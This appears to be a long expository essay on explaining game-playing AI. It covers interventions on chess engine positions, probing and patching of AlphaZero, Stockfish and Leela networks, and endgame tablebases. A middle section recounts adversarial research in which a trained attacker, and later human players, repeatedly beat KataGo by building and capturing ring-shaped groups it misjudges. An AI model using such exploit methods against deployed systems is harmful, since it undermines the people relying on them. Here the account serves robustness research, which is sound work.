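In an invented example of such a test, White has a pawn on h5 and Black's king stands on g8. The engine scores advancing the pawn to h6 0.40 pawns higher than its next choice, a rook move. The story is that the advance restricts the king by keeping it off g7. To test this, an analyst moves the king to the far side of the board, changes nothing else, and runs the same engine for the same time. If the advance still leads by 0.38, that counts against the story, because almost all of the lead remains with no king nearby to restrict. If the lead drops to 0.05, that supports the story.

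This only supports the story, because moving the king also changes other things. The pawn on f7 loses a defender. The king may land on a file where a white rook can attack it, or block its own pieces. The engine will also search different lines, and a different move may become the best alternative. It helps to look at each move's score separately, including the score of a third move unrelated to the story.

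| | Pawn advance | Rook move | Waiting move | Lead of advance over rook move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original position | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| King moved, result A | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| King moved, result B | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| King moved, result C | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The lead is the same in results B and C, but for different reasons. In B, the advance has lost most of its value while the other moves have kept theirs, as the story predicts. In C, the advance is as good as before, but the rook move has improved, perhaps because the rook now attacks the king. Someone who looked only at the lead would wrongly count C as evidence for the story.

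A single altered position always leaves room for this doubt, so it is better to use many. One can put the king on several different squares, or leave it on g8 and move a black rook from f8 to e8, which gives the king a way out. Moving the rook has different side effects from moving the king. Side effects tend to cancel if they raise the lead in some positions and lower it in others, but not if they accompany every change. Moving the king from g8 to any square on the far side stops it defending f7, so the version with the rook is needed.

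The test also needs controls, which are changes of about the same size that should make no difference if the story is right, such as moving a knight on the other wing. If the average lead falls from 0.40 to 0.10 when the king is free and only to 0.35 in the controls, the result supports the story. If it falls to 0.10 in both, the preference was fragile and any disturbance would have removed it. The altered positions should also have roughly the same score as the original, because a lead of 0.40 means less when White is already winning easily. For a claim about one move, all the altered positions should be variations on the position where it was played. Positions from different games test the broader claim that the engine generally makes such advances to restrict kings.

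A related method is to take pieces off the board. *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* adapts a general technique for dividing a program's output among its inputs to give each piece a share of the engine's score. Because a piece's worth depends on what else is on the board, the technique removes pieces in many combinations and averages each piece's effect. It cannot test the story about the king, because a position without a king is not legal. It also explains the score of a position, so explaining a choice between moves requires a separate comparison.

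Researchers can avoid side effects on the board by changing the engine. If its evaluation is hand-written, a programmer could set the weight for king safety to zero and see whether the engine still advances the pawn. For a neural network, researchers have to alter its activations instead.

Few subjects of explanation are this easy to experiment on. A historian, for example, cannot rerun a war with one general in a different place. Björnsson (2024), in the review *Chess and explainable AI*, argues that researchers pursuing playing strength neglected programs that can give understandable reasons, and that chess is a promising place to develop them. Pálsson, whose doctoral work Björnsson supervised, likewise found that games make it possible to measure aspects of explanations that would otherwise be impractical or impossible to measure.

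### The evidence each standard needs

Researchers can test whether a story is plausible by asking strong players if it convinces them. The players should not know who or what wrote it, and the researchers should check how often the players agree with each other. This test need not involve the engine, so a favourable verdict is not evidence about the engine.

Testing whether a story is predictive requires positions that its author has not seen, including some that closely resemble the original but have a different verdict. Press and Golubev's motif generalization score is based on this idea. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) instead have a player read a description of the engine's strategy and then play the position. They also try several replies by the opponent, because advice that works against the expected reply may fail against another. For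 example, they give a set of priorities for noughts and crosses that draws against an opponent who starts in the centre but loses to one who starts in a corner. Giving the player only the names of the relevant concepts, such as "fork" or "king safety", usually helped little. Cui and colleagues call a description "faithful" if a player can recover the engine's moves from it. This test measures prediction, because a description could pass by listing good moves without explaining why the engine chose them.

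To show that a story is faithful, researchers have to change the feature it names, in the position or in the engine, and show that the engine's preference changes as the story implies. They also have to show that suitable control changes don't affect that preference. The result holds only for the engine and search time tested. In one position, Deep Blue preferred a queen move until it had searched more deeply, so a faithful explanation of its choice after three minutes could have been false of its choice after fifteen.

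## What has been found inside chess networks

To test whether a strategic explanation matches what a neural network computes, researchers can record and change any number the network calculates. A network calculates in layers. The first layer takes in the board, each later layer works on the results so far, and the last produces the policy or the value. The numbers in between are the network's activations. Most research on activations studies the network without search.

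### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple formula that reads a concept from the activations in one layer. To build one, researchers collect positions for which they know the answer, such as whether White has both bishops, and record the activations for each. They then fit

predicted concept = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

where the a's are activations and the fitting procedure adjusts the w's and b. The network itself does not change. If the formula also works on new positions, the layer contains the information in a form that is easy to read. Researchers often fit a second probe to an untrained network for comparison, because the input already shows where the pieces stand.

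A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information. A network has to represent where the pawns are, so a probe might be able to count those on dark squares even if the count never affected a move.

Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, measured how closely a concept's presence in Stockfish's network matches its use in play. They retrained the network six times, each time leaving out every position with a certain feature, such as only one player having a pair of bishops. Each handicapped network then played 9,000 games against the normal one, both with Stockfish's search. Leaving out the bishop pair lowered the network's rating by 21.7 points and leaving out the knight pair lowered it by 10.0, although probes detected the two concepts almost equally well in the normal network. Across the six concepts, the accuracy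 of a linear probe correlated at 0.69 with the rating loss, but this figure is rough, because with only six concepts chance alone would produce a correlation this strong about one time in eight. The contrast between bishops and knights is better evidence that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to a concept's importance.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in a network trained only by self-play. They fitted linear probes to its layers at many points during training. The concepts included the terms of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, such as king safety and threats, and its total score. The researchers measured each probe's fit by r², the share of a concept's variation that the probe accounts for, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that always guesses the average.

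The probe for Stockfish 8's total score reached an r² above 0.75. Another probe could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. Probes could detect material early in training and subtler concepts later. McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's value output from the human concepts. Material had the most weight early on, and king safety and mobility gained weight as training continued.

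Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the paper, compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He thought the version after 32,000 training steps valued material better than the one after 16,000. He also thought that it had improved at king safety in unbalanced positions by 64,000 steps, and that by 128,000 it could better tell which attacks would succeed. This order roughly matches the probe results, which is encouraging because Kramnik studied moves, while the probes were applied to activations. But studying games cannot show which activations caused the improvement, and McGrath and colleagues warn that their probes show only correlation.

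Much of the network also remained unexplained. An r² of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variation in Stockfish's score unaccounted for, and a good fit to that score does not mean that AlphaZero evaluates positions the way Stockfish does. For some concepts, the fit worsened in the later layers. When the researchers broke the activations down into recurring patterns without choosing concepts first, they could not interpret many of those from the later layers.

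Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar decline in a different, 18-layer network that plays without search. Their probes recognised six concepts, including knight outposts and control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy in early layers. They conclude that the later layers become "alien", because accuracy had dropped to between 50 and 65 per cent by layer 15, and guessing would score about 50 per cent.

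The decline may instead be a limit of the probes. Pálsson and Björnsson trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then rebuild it from them. As training went on, a linear probe on the 32 numbers became worse at detecting whether White had a queen, yet the network could rebuild the position almost perfectly, so the information was still there. Lomasov and colleagues tried a more flexible probe, but it scored below the linear ones even in standard positions. It may have had too few examples, with about 1,500 of these positions for training and testing.

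Probes also find only the concepts that researchers think to look for. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) instead trained a second network to break activations down into 8,192 separate features, and only afterwards looked at what made each one active. They found many recognisable chess ideas, each tied to particular squares. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) extracts features from Leela in a similar way, then changes some of them to check whether they affect the network's calculation as expected. Another group has used AlphaZero's activations to find concepts that grandmasters did not know.

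### King safety in Stockfish's network

In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) compared Stockfish 14.1's hand-written and neural evaluations on the same 100,000 positions. They tried to reproduce each evaluation's scores as a weighted sum of the hand-written concepts, then calculated how much each concept contributed to the variation the sum explained.

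| Concept | Share in the hand-written score | Share in the network's score |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.573 | 0.412 |
| How winnable the position is | 0.147 | 0.187 |
| King safety | 0.086 | 0.019 |
| Passed pawns | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| Mobility | 0.035 | 0.023 |
| Threats | 0.012 | 0.004 |

According to the paper's text, the concepts together explain less than half of the variation in the network's score, but the shares it lists for all thirteen add up to about three quarters. Either way, a substantial part of the network's evaluation has no counterpart in the old formula.

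King safety lost more of its share than any other concept, but the network does not ignore the king. In positions where the two evaluations disagreed about which side was clearly better, Pálsson and Björnsson found that the hand-written one often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could immediately attack the king, while the network judged such attacks more realistically. So "it values king safety" is reasonable if it means that the network's score responds to real attacks on the king. An annotator would normally explain the phrase in terms of pawn shelter and weak squares, but the evidence does not support the claim that the network adds these up as the old formula did.

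The network also gave good scores to positions with forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote, where the hand-written evaluation would have needed search to find the threat. It may have done this by recognising familiar patterns, without calculating future moves.

### Future moves in Leela's network

Whether a network calculates ahead is a question about how it reaches its output, so a probe alone cannot answer it. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's policy network, which has 15 layers and keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook goes to h4 with checkmate. To find out whether the network uses information about the rook move when it chooses the knight move, they used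 activation patching:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and note the probability of the correct move.
2. Make a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, so that a different move becomes best. Run the network on this version and save its activations.
3. Run the puzzle again, but replace the activations of one square in one layer with the saved ones.
4. See how far the probability of the correct move falls.

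If it falls a lot, the network needed the information held at that square in that layer. The researchers chose changes that strongly affected Leela but hardly affected a weaker network, so that the test would detect more than simple pattern recognition.

In the middle layers, the destination square of the third move had a large effect. In the example this is h4, which the rook has yet to reach. Replacing this square's activations in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13. For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the first move's destination and the square they had altered. This averaged 0.55, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 37.

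The square h4 might matter for some reason other than the rook's future move there. Jenner and colleagues tested this using attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information between squares. Of the 360 heads, 78 each follow the moves of one type of piece. If the third move of the solution was a rook move, the researchers blocked the information that rook heads carried away from the square the rook would move to. This should hide what the rook could do from there, such as give checkmate. In 60 per cent of puzzles with longer solutions, such a block reduced the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other types of piece had little effect.

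One head in layer 12 often moved information from the third move's destination square to the first move's destination square. Setting the single number that controls this transfer to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe modelled on this head predicted the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on an untrained network.

The interventions are strong evidence because they show that the network uses information about future moves as well as containing it, but they cover a narrow set of positions. The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker one did not. In 83 per cent of these, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. The experiments also did not test whether the network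 compares different lines. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) later found evidence that it considers several lines and processes information up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly between positions.

### Solutions that the network finds and does not play

Jenner and colleagues included only puzzles that the network solved, whereas Sandmann and colleagues studied the same network's failures. Using a method called the logit lens, they fed the activations from each layer straight into the output stage to see which move the network would choose if it stopped there. The moves were sensible enough to compare in a tournament, where the policy had a rating of 1,082 after layer 10, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 at the end of the network.

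Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which an intermediate layer gave the correct solution but the final output did not. They used the same filters as Jenner and colleagues. They also required the full network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 per cent once the earlier moves had been played, which makes it unlikely that an intermediate layer had picked the first move by luck. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of the puzzles, and the network chose a quiet move instead in 68.3 per cent.

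To test whether look-ahead had failed in these positions, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments. They found the same pattern as in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. The destination of the third move was again unusually important in the middle layers, and a probe could predict the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles. In 63.4 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the correct move was still the top choice just before the last step of the last layer.

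The researchers suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the solution. To measure such a preference, they calculated how much a concept would change on average if one picked moves according to the policy:

expected change = Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(before)]

Here π(m) is the probability of move m and c is one of Stockfish 8's hand-written terms. Suppose a policy gives 70 per cent to a quiet move that improves the player's king safety by 20 centipawns, and 30 per cent to a sacrifice that reduces it by 30. The expected change is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30 = +5, so this policy slightly favours king safety. In Leela's early and middle layers, the policy favoured making threats and exposing the enemy king. In the late layers, it shifted towards protecting the player's king and reducing the opponent's threats.

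To test whether this shift caused the failures, they used a method called steering, pushing the activations in the direction that lowers such a preference. They calculated the direction from ordinary positions, not puzzles. The best setting, which reduced the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13, recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. Pushing in random directions helped much less.

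On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same setting solved 519 that the network had failed and lost 129 that it had solved. It recovered 62.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, but also solved 34.4 per cent of those that no layer had solved before. By these figures, nearly half of the 519 gains came from puzzles where the network had no solution to override. So besides stopping the network from overriding solutions, steering makes it more aggressive in general, which helps in puzzles because their solutions are so often sacrifices. The experiment shows that the preference for safety affects the choice of move, but it probably overstates how many failures are due to that preference alone.

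### Deeper layers at higher skill settings

Maia-3, one of the networks described in *Chessformer*, imitates human players and takes a rating as part of its input, so the same network can play like a beginner or an expert. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, used this to study where in the network a move comes from. He switched off each of its 128 attention heads in turn, at every rating setting from 700 to 2500, and measured how much the score of a given move changed. He then averaged the heads' layer numbers, giving more weight to heads with larger effects.

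In an example with two heads, if switching off the one in layer 2 changes the score by 0.6 and switching off the one in layer 5 changes it by 0.2, the average depth is (2 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.2) / 0.8 = 2.75. If the effect of the layer 5 head grows to 0.6, the average rises to 3.5, even though the effect of the layer 2 head has not changed.

Litman found roughly this for forks, moves that attack the king and queen at once. As the setting rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. The contribution of one head in layer 2 stayed about the same, while those of two heads in layers 5 and 7 grew to 30 per cent of the total effect on knight forks together.

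The shift to deeper layers supports the claim that more of the network's later calculation goes into a move at higher settings, but not that the network looks further ahead, as Litman points out stronger human players do. A deeper layer is a later stage of calculation, not a later move in the game. If the shift came from looking further ahead, it should be larger for longer solutions. Compared with the best other move in the same position, the extra shift was 0.15 of a layer for checkmate in one move, 0.10 for checkmate in two and 0.12 for checkmate in three, which are too close to tell apart. Even blunders shifted by 0.2 to 0.3 of a layer.

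### Stories about the network and the engine

If Leela's network plays a mating sacrifice without search, the explanation "it saw the mate" has real support. In positions like this, information about the mating move helps produce the sacrifice. To confirm the explanation for a particular game, someone would have to patch that position, because the effects vary considerably between puzzles.

The explanation "it missed the mate" is less reliable. In 45.6 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the solution ends in checkmate, and the network had ranked the correct first move highest in an earlier layer before playing something else. The explanation "it judged the quiet move to be better" is usually wrong too. Sandmann and colleagues found that in 97 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the network's value output gave the player a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move its policy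 ranked highest.

The explanation "It values king safety" holds for Leela's policy as a general tendency, since steering against king safety also changed which puzzles the network solved. It is weaker as an explanation of a single quiet move, because the move may have other merits and steering failed to recover more than a quarter of the forgotten puzzles.

The full engine's moves need a different explanation, because search can correct the policy. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela uses in training on the forgotten puzzles. On average, 93.1 per cent of the visits went to the correct move, and it received the most visits in 99.4 per cent of the puzzles. An annotator who sees the full engine play such a sacrifice can therefore point to the lines it searched, without claiming anything about what its network computes. The preference for safety still delays the search in exploring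 the sacrifice, because the policy gives that move a low probability. The engine needed more search to solve forgotten puzzles with the last layer's policy than with the previous layer's, although the last layer helped in puzzles that the network already solved.

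## Surrounded groups in Go: an engine without the understanding credited to it

Go players say that KataGo reads life and death, meaning that it knows which groups will survive. In ordinary games this description predicts its play very well, but in 2022 researchers found a kind of group whose survival it misjudged. KataGo lost such groups to an opponent of beginner's strength, usually after estimating its chance of winning at better than 99 per cent for most of the game. Search had found the right move in nearly all the puzzles where Leela's policy had dropped it, but it did not remove this elementary weakness in KataGo.

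### Groups that form a ring

These groups form closed rings around some enemy stones. If the enemy also surrounds the ring from outside, the ring needs two eyes or enough liberties to win a capturing race, like any other group. Being a ring doesn't change how many liberties it has.

David Wu, KataGo's author, thinks the networks learn a shortcut that ignores this. Posting as lightvector in the forum discussion *Ars Technica article about go*, he compared the shortcut to walking along a group in every direction, counting eyes and liberties until one reaches the ends. A ring has no ends, so one keeps walking and counts the same liberties again. He called this an oversimplification.

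In an invented example, a black group has four liberties and the white group around it has seven. Neither has two eyes, so they are in a capturing race. White needs four moves to capture and Black needs seven, so Black loses even when moving first. Counting liberties by walking along the black group from one end to the other gives four if the group is a line, but if it is a ring, the count depends on how many times the walk goes round.

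| Times round the ring | Black's liberties as counted | White's liberties | Expected winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 | White |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | Black |
| 3 | 12 | 7 | Black |

After the second lap, Black seems to win the race even if White moves first, so defending seems unnecessary. Each layer of KataGo's network mostly combines information from neighbouring points, so information could travel round a ring in a similar way, though no network literally walks along a group.

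Rings are also an exception to a rule of thumb about eyes, as Wu explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. An eye is usually false, meaning it won't keep the group alive, if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. In a ring, two such eyes can still keep the group alive, in a shape players call a two-headed dragon.

Wu estimates that the shortcut works for more than 99.9 per cent of the data from natural games. Even when the reasoning is wrong, the group often lives, so training put little pressure on the network to learn a more complicated method.

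### An attacker that plays badly and wins

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an engine to beat KataGo by any legal means; they did not set out to study rings. The engine started with a random network and played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, using KataGo's own policy to predict KataGo's replies. As the engine improved, the researchers matched it against stronger versions of KataGo, and then against versions that used more search.

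The first attacker learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. The researchers blocked this with a rule about passing and trained a second attacker, which learned to capture rings. Its training took about 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's. Wu had noticed a few years earlier that Go networks misjudged rings, but nobody had known that an opponent could create rings repeatedly, game after game.

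| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, it needs more than an hour per move on high-end home hardware. The attacker itself played more than 2,300 games on the Go server KGS and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

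One game shows how the attacker wins. Before move 10, KataGo, playing Black, estimated its chance of winning at over 90 per cent. At move 20 the attacker began building a small, dead-looking group in one corner area, which KataGo surrounded with a ring of stones. From move 74 the attacker slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189, and the team's Go expert said that someone who had played for a few months might find the moves needed. KataGo played elsewhere and lost the whole ring.

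More search helps in some positions but not in others. In ten decisive positions from games against an earlier version of the attacker, KataGo had chosen a losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. The final attacker set traps that took longer to close. Researchers tested KataGo on five positions from games it had lost at a million visits per move, and it still chose a losing move in all five with a billion visits.

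### Wins by hand and against other engines

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert and an amateur player, studied the attacker's games and learned to set the trap without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on KGS at the time, a version of KataGo run independently of the team. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another engine, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits per move.

Pelrine won even after giving the KGS bot nine handicap stones, which are extra moves at the start. A human professional with that advantage would beat practically anyone. For comparison, Shin Jin-seo, one of the world's top professionals, received two stones when he beat KataGo in a 2026 match.

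Without further training, the computer attacker won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the attacker was still predicting its opponents' replies with KataGo's policy, and even the best human players almost never beat these engines. People have since used the trap by hand against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. Because the trap works against separately trained engines, the weakness is unlikely to be an accident of KataGo's training.

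### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022 Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training. At first 0.08 per cent of its self-play games started from one. He spent hours preparing contrasting examples by hand, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties. By May 2023 a version of KataGo using search had beaten the original attacker in all 400 test games. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against this version, and the attacker won 47 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

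Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested KataGo again after more of this training and tried two repairs of their own. In the first, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The second addressed Wu's suggestion that the cause of the weakness might be KataGo's convolutional network, in which each layer combines information mainly from small neighbourhoods of the board. They trained a new engine with a vision transformer, in which a single layer can combine information from any points on the board.

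The table shows how often attackers won after training against each engine.

| Engine under attack | At 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | not given | 78% |

A different attacker played each version of KataGo, so the rise between December 2023 and May 2024 does not mean that the engine got worse. Most of these attackers needed far less computation than the engines they beat, but the one used against the vision transformer needed more than four times as much as that engine. The original attacker, which had never played a transformer before, also won 2.5 per cent of its games against this one at 512 visits, so the new type of network had not removed the weakness.

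The nine rounds are the most informative of these experiments. Each new version of KataGo, with a little search, usually beat all the attackers it had trained against. The next attacker won with a ring of a different size, in a different place or with different stones inside. Tseng and colleagues report that people barely notice these differences and find every variant about equally easy to defend against. The training had some effect. A separately trained attacker won 81 per cent of games against the final version at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096.

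With convolution ruled out as the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an engine that plays only itself may never have to deal with such groups. A later experiment suggests that self-play is not the whole explanation. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. They then had the original attacker play each network from positions that already contained a ring. It beat the purely convolutional network in 70.4 per cent of games, and the network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers in 23.9 per cent. Human games hardly ever contain large rings either, so the shortage of examples may matter more than who played the games.

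The mixed network is an improvement, but Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against it, a test that earlier repairs failed. They also had both networks predict the final owner of each point, from +1 for Black to −1 for White. The average squared error on the ring positions fell from 2.58 to 1.07 with the mixed network, but always predicting 0, for "undecided", would have given an error of about 1.

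Wu says in the Go Magic interview that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that "from a fundamental research perspective, the issue is still unsolved". Examples can't cover every kind of capturing race, because races vary in too many ways, such as the number of groups, the sizes of their eyes and the liberties they share. He therefore expects that the network will still misevaluate some large ring with the wrong combination of features.

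KataGo has newer networks than those tested in 2024. Its training site announced a very strong large network in April 2026, and AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports that the project has since released transformer networks that misread complicated fights less often. There seem to be no published results yet for attackers trained against these networks. The earlier experiments give little reason to assume that greater strength or a transformer will be enough to stop such attackers.

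### What ordinary games could not show

Saying that the engine "reads life and death" predicts its play well in ordinary games, and a teacher can go on using that explanation there. But saying that it "counts along the group until it reaches the ends" leads to nearly the same predictions in those games. Millions more ordinary games would hardly help to decide between the two explanations, because deciding requires positions where their predictions differ.

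Wang and colleagues constructed such positions in pairs. In one pair, changing the colour of a single stone breaks the ring but does not affect any group's liberties, whether any group lives or dies, or the best next moves, and it changes the score by at most a point. If KataGo judged life and death itself, it should have evaluated the two positions almost the same. Instead, many versions of the network, running without search, evaluated them very differently.

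The researchers also compared the network's activations for the whole ring and the broken one, and two sets in layer 26 differed strongly. As a control, they moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and the two sets showed no unusual difference. Training on rings had changed the same two sets. This links them to the weakness, but the researchers did not test whether altering the activations would change the evaluation, so the cause may lie elsewhere in the network.

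The pairs are strong evidence against the claim that KataGo reads life and death in general, but weaker evidence for Wu's explanation, since any method that fails on rings would produce a similar result. A more specific test would add liberties one at a time. If the network counts each liberty of a ring two or three times, one extra liberty should raise its confidence in a ring about as much as two or three extra liberties would in the version with the ring broken.

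### Whether people make the same mistake

On one view, KataGo understands life and death but has a gap where it lacks experience. People also misjudge unfamiliar shapes, and nobody concludes that they don't understand life and death. Wu says that the two-headed dragon fools human players at first. Even expert references may be incomplete. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) tested programs built to solve life-and-death problems on seven from a dictionary by the grandmaster Cho Chikun. For two of the seven, the programs found answers that differed from the book's. The programs also misjudged some rare patterns.

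Experience with a position affects how well an engine plays it. Wu tried KataGo on a famous problem from the early 1700s, in which more than a dozen connected stones have one liberty left but the opponent cannot safely capture them yet. The ordinary network played it very badly. After a week of training on that one position, KataGo found new moves that human analysts then built on.

How well learning carries over to new cases separates the two readings better than the first mistake does. Someone who understands why a ring's liberties count only once can apply this to a ring of any size. Wu says that people usually pick up the idea from a few examples, whereas the networks need a great many and still fail on some new arrangements. The nine rounds of training support his claim about the networks. The claim about people is plausible, but he bases it on experience of the game rather than a controlled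 comparison.

Tseng and colleagues propose a standard for comparing engines with people. An engine fails it if an all-knowing observer could pick moments in a game when a person of ordinary skill, without hindsight, would reliably choose much better moves than the engine. They judge that an amateur would defend against their ring attacks almost every time, by capturing the stones inside the ring in time. The standard slightly favors the person, because being asked to step in at a particular move hints that something is wrong.

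Surviving the attack does not prove understanding either. Tseng and colleagues note that some beginners capture stones that are already dead, which wastes moves but can happen to remove the stones inside a ring. An early version of KataGo escaped some attacks in a similar way, by making defensive moves it didn't seem to need. In a fair experiment, people and engines would therefore have to judge whether the group is alive as well as choose a move. Both would see the same pairs of whole and broken rings, get a few worked examples, and then be tested on rings of new sizes with different stones inside. If the engine's errors disappeared as quickly as the people's, inexperience would be the better explanation. If they kept returning whenever the ring was whole, the engine would be using a rule that only resembles life and death in ordinary games.

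## Endgame tables that play perfectly without reasons

KataGo misjudged rings because its network estimates which groups will live. In chess endings with only a few pieces, an engine does not have to estimate, because a tablebase lists every legal position with a given set of pieces, along with its correct result. A program that looks up its moves there plays perfectly without having any reasons for them.

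### Working backwards from checkmate

Ken Thompson of Bell Labs built many of the early tables. ChessBase's *Perfect endgame play* describes the method as marking positions backwards from checkmate. For an ending that White is trying to win, it works like this:

1. List every legal placement of the pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. Mark the positions in which Black is in checkmate.
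3. Mark each White position from which some move reaches a marked Black position.
4. Mark each Black position from which every move reaches a marked White position.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, recording the number of moves to the end, until a round adds no new marks.

Suppose Black has three moves, after which White wins in 4, 6 and 9 moves. Black will choose the one that loses in 9. If a fourth move led to a position that never received a mark, Black would choose that move and avoid losing. This is minimax applied to every position at once. The method doesn't need to evaluate unfinished positions because every line continues to the end of the game.

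*Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) calculates the size of an endgame table for a queen against two bishops. Turning and reflecting the board reduces the placements of the two kings to 462. Each bishop can stand on the 32 squares of its colour and the queen on all 64, which gives 462 × 32 × 32 × 64, or about 30 million positions. The table needs two bytes for each position, one for White to move and one for Black to move.

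Each byte in the table stores only a distance to the win. To choose a move, the program looks up the position after each legal move and picks the move with the lowest number. If one move wins in 31 and another in 32, it plays the first only because 31 is lower.

Even the lowest number depends on what the programmer chose to count. Some tables count moves to checkmate, and others count moves to a capture that leads to a simpler won ending. In one 246-move win with a rook and knight against two knights, White followed a table of the second kind and took a knight on move 243. Another rook move would have given checkmate one move sooner. An annotator could easily have found a strategic reason for the capture, but White made it because the table counted moves to a capture.

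### Endings that turned out to be wins

In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz declared that two bishops could not normally beat a knight. Their defence puts the knight diagonally next to a corner square, with the king beside it. Nobody refuted their claim for over a century. John Roycroft, who edited the endgame magazine *EG*, suggested that Thompson compute the ending. The results, published in 1983, showed that the bishops win from almost every position, although it can take 66 moves to capture the knight safely. A queen also usually beats two bishops, though it can take up to 71 moves.

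The wins became longer still with six pieces. Stiller (1996), in *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames*, reported a win of 243 moves, and the longest checkmate in the seven-piece tables takes 549. Most of these wins are useless in a real game, because a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. From 1989 the world chess federation allowed 75 moves for a few endings, including two bishops against a knight, but it went back to 50 for all of them in 1992.

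Some players used the new knowledge anyway. At Linares in 1992, Jan Timman and Jonathan Speelman adjourned a game that could lead to two bishops against a knight. According to *A Database as a Second*, Timman prepared with published computer analysis and won.

### Masters facing perfect play

In 1977 Thompson brought his table for queen against rook to a conference in Toronto. Van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* quotes an account by Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence. Chess masters could ordinarily win this ending with the queen against any human, but Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, tried many times and could not beat the table. They wanted to know the key ideas behind its defence, but the program could not provide them, and neither could Thompson.

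The grandmaster Walter Browne also failed on his first try against Thompson's table. He studied the ending, tried again from another position and captured the rook on the fiftieth move, just in time. He had learned enough to win, but he still didn't always play the best moves.

Roycroft sent a 71-move win with queen against two bishops to thirteen masters, analysts and endgame specialists and asked them to describe its main features. Three replied, and Michie and Hayes-Michie printed their answers without names. One found the win "very hard to understand" and saw no phases in it, only features such as sudden long queen moves. Another divided it into phases at moves 5, 24 and 60. The third divided it at moves 10 and 43, and compared the queen to a dog driving sheep into a pen while the king keeps watch.

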